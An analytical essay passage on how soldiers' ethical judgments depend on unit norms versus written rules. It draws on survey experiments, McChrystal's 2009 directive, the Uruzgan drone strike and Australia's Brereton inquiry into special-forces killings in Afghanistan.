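All these changes except the one in hitting and kicking were too large to be likely by chance. But there was no untrained brigade for comparison, so something else during those months may have caused some of the improvement. Soldiers who had just heard what their leaders expected may also have given the expected answers, even anonymously. On the other hand, the brigade's figures would probably have got worse without the training. The later sample had seen somewhat more combat, which was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and the 2007 survey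 had found that misconduct generally rose during the first nine or ten months of a deployment.

The motivation claim would predict the greater willingness to report comrades. But the share of soldiers who did not know how to respond also fell, from 30 to 11 percent, which suggests that some had lacked knowledge of what to do as well as motivation. People outside their platoons had written the script, however, and thousands of soldiers received it in about an hour. If the script supplied the missing knowledge, that knowledge could be put into words, and Collins would call it relational knowledge.

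The discussions may have added something beyond the script. Warner and colleagues think the discussions mattered more than the choice of films, because leaders made clear what they expected and units became more aware of ethical problems. Their study cannot show this, since the whole brigade received both the script and the discussions. In a trial, some companies could be taught the script by a visiting instructor and others by their own leaders. If the companies taught by their own leaders then agreed more closely about cases the script did not mention, that would be evidence for the interpretation claim.

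### The influence of comrades' opinions

Andrew Bell, a political scientist, has tested more directly how much soldiers' judgments depend on what the rest of their unit thinks. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, Terry and McQuinn's 2018 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, summarises his surveys of 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise their commander whether to attack an insurgent bomb-maker who was staying in a residential area, knowing that the attack would probably kill or injure civilians.

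*Double-edged sword*, published on the Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, reports that most of those who received no further information favoured the attack. Support was lower among soldiers who read that the unit's legal officer thought it would violate the law of war. Opinion was roughly neutral among those who read instead that most of the unit considered the attack unethical. Those who read both statements tended to oppose the attack, officers most clearly.

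No real unit was present to reward or punish anyone for these answers. Some soldiers may have imagined how they would look to their comrades, but it seems more likely that they treated their comrades' opinion as evidence of what was right. This gives some support to the interpretation claim. In the study by Elad-Strenger and colleagues, by contrast, people who learned what their political side thought about civilian deaths did not change their own views. A unit may have an authority over its members that a political camp lacks. Still, soldiers were also influenced by the legal officer, who was not one of their comrades and was applying a written standard.

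In another experiment, Bell set the share of comrades who objected to an operation at 25, 50 or 75 percent. Soldiers in both armies moved towards restraint as the share rose, but the effect weakened above 50 percent. Terry and McQuinn conclude that those who want restraint need to persuade only about half a unit. The same might be true of those who want less restraint, though Bell did not test this.

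In the interviews and surveys, the threat of punishment under military law influenced soldiers, especially officers, but informal norms and "army values" influenced them more. Junior soldiers paid most attention to the example of junior non-commissioned officers, the corporals and sergeants who lead them every day. The surveys also suggested that these influential leaders may themselves be more resistant to restraint, which researchers call a paradox of rank. An army can therefore teach its officers the right standard while the corporals and sergeants below them fail to uphold it.

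An exercise at Australia's Royal Military College fits the motivation claim better. Instructors kept cadets short of sleep and food for a week, then tried to involve them in simulated unlawful acts. Many went along. When the instructors later played back anonymised recordings, the cadets were shocked at themselves. Once they had rested, they could recognise the breach without anyone explaining the standard to them.

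Soldiers also seem to keep the standards they were taught when they move from school to a unit. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 US officer trainees in three programmes that taught the same norms for very different numbers of hours. By the end of the four-year programme at West Point, cadets put protecting civilians ahead of protecting their own unit. Trainees in the shorter programmes changed little on that question, and a comparison group of civilian students did not change at all. According to the ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, the wish to protect their own troops and gain a military advantage makes soldiers less inclined to put civilians first.

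Bell then asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers. The graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and on protecting civilians, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Units whose leaders talked about ethics were much more likely to make protecting civilians a priority, even after Bell allowed for enemy threat, morale and discipline. But each veteran rated both the leader and the unit, so pride in the unit might have raised both ratings. The results suggest that a leader can bring a standard into a unit from outside, but they don't show whether he can keep it there if the sergeants disagree with him.

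### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He thought that killing civilians, even lawfully, would lose the war. Terry and McQuinn describe this stricter standard, known as "courageous restraint", and cite a survey experiment that supports his reasoning. It found that harm by international forces increased Afghans' support for the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did not increase support for international forces.

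The United Nations attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The number fell even though many more foreign troops had arrived and the fighting had spread. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, so the 2009 directive cannot account for the whole decline. But written orders from headquarters probably changed how units across the country used force, which suggests that units did not have to develop the stricter standard themselves.

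But McChrystal wrote in the directive that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and expected his troops to absorb his intent. Some commanders added restrictions, and when General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he forbade subordinates to tighten the rules further without his approval. The same text had come to require different things in different parts of one army, as the interpretation claim would predict. The motivation claim could also explain this if some commanders understood the directive but added restrictions to protect their careers.

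### Uruzgan: a crew talks itself into a strike

The crew in the example of the boy on the wall read its rule humanely, but members of a crew can also correct one another in the wrong direction. On 21 February 2010, seven months after McChrystal's directive, a US drone crew in Nevada spent several hours watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. A US special forces team was operating some miles away, and the crew suspected that the vehicles were carrying fighters to attack it. The vehicles were carrying civilians, including women and children. Helicopters fired on them and killed as many as 23 people.

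A transcript of the crew's conversation later became public. Intelligence analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported seeing children. Members of the crew doubted the report and complained about it. Later messages used the word "adolescents" instead of "children", and the crew discussed how a teenager with a weapon could be as dangerous as an adult. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban, although most people in Afghanistan pray.

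The crew's behaviour fits the interpretation claim. The rules protected children, but someone had to decide who counted as a child in blurred video, and the crew settled this by responding to one another's remarks. Each response made the next hostile reading easier. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the crew knew the travellers were civilians and wanted to kill them anyway. Stronger peer enforcement would have made things worse, because the crew was overruling the analysts, who most needed support.

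Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the Army, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew, along with failures at the command posts that should have questioned it. McChrystal reprimanded several officers. McHale did not belong to the crew and reached his verdict from recordings, interviews and the written rules. He also knew how the strike had ended, which can make weak evidence look weaker than it did at the time. But hindsight can't explain the whole verdict, since the analysts in Florida had reported the children before anyone fired.

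### The Brereton inquiry

In Australia, the failure was harder to explain as a misreading. Paul Brereton, a judge and a major general in the army reserve, spent four years investigating rumours about Australian special forces in Afghanistan. His report, published in November 2020, found credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 prisoners, farmers and other civilians in 23 incidents, none of them in the heat of battle. It implicated 25 current or former members of the armed forces, some as accessories.

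According to the inquiry, some patrol commanders ordered new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, which soldiers called "blooding". Patrols also carried spare weapons and radios, known as "throwdowns", to place beside the dead so that they would look like fighters in photographs. Newcomers learned these practices as Collins says people learn any group's standards, by living and working among its members, so a recruit who learned his patrol's standards well would have learned to commit murder and hide it.

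The throwdowns also show that the men who used them knew the written standard. A soldier who puts a radio beside a dead farmer expects outsiders to ask whether the farmer was a fighter, and knows that he wasn't. The patrol had given these soldiers stronger reasons to break the law without changing their understanding of it, so the motivation claim explains their conduct better than the interpretation claim does. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the crew seems to have believed its own account.

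Terry and McQuinn had warned two years earlier that informal norms were "a double-edged sword". They wrote that bonds between soldiers are especially strong in special forces, whose small units work far from headquarters, and that witnesses rarely come forward when loyalty to the unit outweighs loyalty to the army. They added that Australia had held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and that new cases kept appearing. Bell's Australian respondents belonged to the same army as the men Brereton investigated. Bell's surveys may describe that army's general standard quite accurately but still give a poor idea of what happens inside a closed patrol.

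Outsiders such as Afghan villagers and human rights workers complained about killings for years, but officers tended to dismiss the complaints as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan*, which Bell co-wrote, gives Australian commanders credit for publishing the inquiry's findings and for allowing the Red Cross study, but calls this openness only a first step.

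Criminal cases have moved slowly. In March 2023 police charged a former special forces soldier with the war crime of murder over the shooting of an Afghan man in a field in 2012, the first such charge against an Australian soldier under Australian law. By the end of 2025, no court had convicted anyone of the killings. In June 2023 Ben Roberts-Smith, one of the country's most decorated soldiers, lost a civil defamation case against newspapers that had accused him of murdering prisoners and civilians. The judge found on the balance of probabilities that several of the accusations were true. Roberts-Smith denies them, and he lost his appeal in 2025. Some of the most important evidence against him came from men who had served beside him, so not everyone kept the patrols' code of silence.

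### What an outsider can judge from the written rules

McHale and Brereton both judged units they did not belong to, and both relied on written standards. This suggests that at least a minimum of the judgment can be separated from the unit. The Geneva Conventions forbid killing prisoners, and an outsider who knows that a man was unarmed and in handcuffs can apply that rule without ever having been on patrol. She needs help to establish the facts, especially if the patrol has planted a radio, but not to understand the rule.

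Uruzgan is less clear because the crew misread the evidence. An outsider might not know how much weight to give a blurred shape or a change in speed. She could still apply some simple requirements, such as that an analyst's report of children be passed on unchanged and resolved before anyone fires. An armed force can write such requirements down and have outsiders enforce them, which the Pentagon's civilian harm staff could have done more easily before the 2025 cuts.

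This minimum leaves out most of the analyst's skill. It would stop a crew from relabelling a child as a fighter, but it would not help her recognise that men who load long bundles without hurrying are probably farmers, or decide when a vague doubt justifies a delay. The interpretation claim may still be right about those decisions. Reasonable commanders also seem to agree in clear cases and disagree in close ones, so outsiders may well be able to judge only the clear ones.

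### Groups inside larger groups

Collins could reply that McHale and Brereton were not really outsiders. In his later work he describes society as fractal, with small groups nested inside larger ones and sharing much of what the larger ones take for granted. A patrol belongs to a regiment, the regiment to an army and the army to a nation. Both investigators were generals who had spent years learning what their armies expected. On this view, the bad patrols had drifted from a standard that the wider army and society still held, and the written rule seemed sufficient only because its readers had already learned how to apply it.

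This reply is partly right. To understand the word "prisoner", a reader has to know when a man who has dropped his rifle counts as having surrendered, and soldiers learn some of that from other soldiers. The reply also explains why the patrols hid the killings from their own headquarters, since they still belonged to an army that would have condemned them.

The Afghan villagers are more of a problem for Collins. They did not belong to the Australian Army or to Australian society, but they could still see that shooting a handcuffed farmer was murder. Collins could again appeal to a larger group and say that nearly all human societies teach people not to kill the helpless. That may be true, but then almost everyone has the knowledge, and an armed force has no reason to think that only one particular unit can supply it.

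The reply also risks making the group view impossible to test. If an investigator agrees with a unit, defenders of the view can attribute his judgment to the unit's standard. If he condemns the unit, they can attribute his judgment to the army's standard, and if a later generation condemns the army, to society's. To avoid this, Collins would have to say in advance which group carries which part of the judgment and what he expects to happen to people who leave that group.

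Researchers could then give the same unpublished cases to a drone crew, other crews in the same army, officers from an allied army, civilians at home and villagers from the place concerned. If the reply is right, nearly everyone should agree about the man in handcuffs, while answers about when to wait should differ more the further people are from the crew. Former members' answers should also gradually diverge from the crew's on waiting but not on prisoners. If people within the crew disagreed about waiting as much as strangers did, the crew would have no standard of its own, and Turner's account of individual habits would explain the results better.

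A language model would be a useful extra participant because it did not grow up in any of these groups. Researchers could give it the written rules and the transcript of an unpublished case like Uruzgan. If it flagged the change from "children" to "adolescents", Collins could reply that it had learned society's standard from text, which he and Thorne accept is possible to some extent in their recent work. An armed force would still have a way to apply that part of the standard without relying on the crew.

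So the reply may save Collins's claim that judgment depends on society, but it weakens any claim that judgment depends on the unit. If the wider army holds the standard, an officer from another part of the army can apply it, and should sometimes overrule the people who know the valley best. The larger group doesn't always have the better standard, though. The air forces that burned Hamburg and Tokyo were much larger than any patrol, and their members corrected one another too. The group view can explain how the patrol's standard came to differ from the army's, but we need a further argument to show which of them was right.
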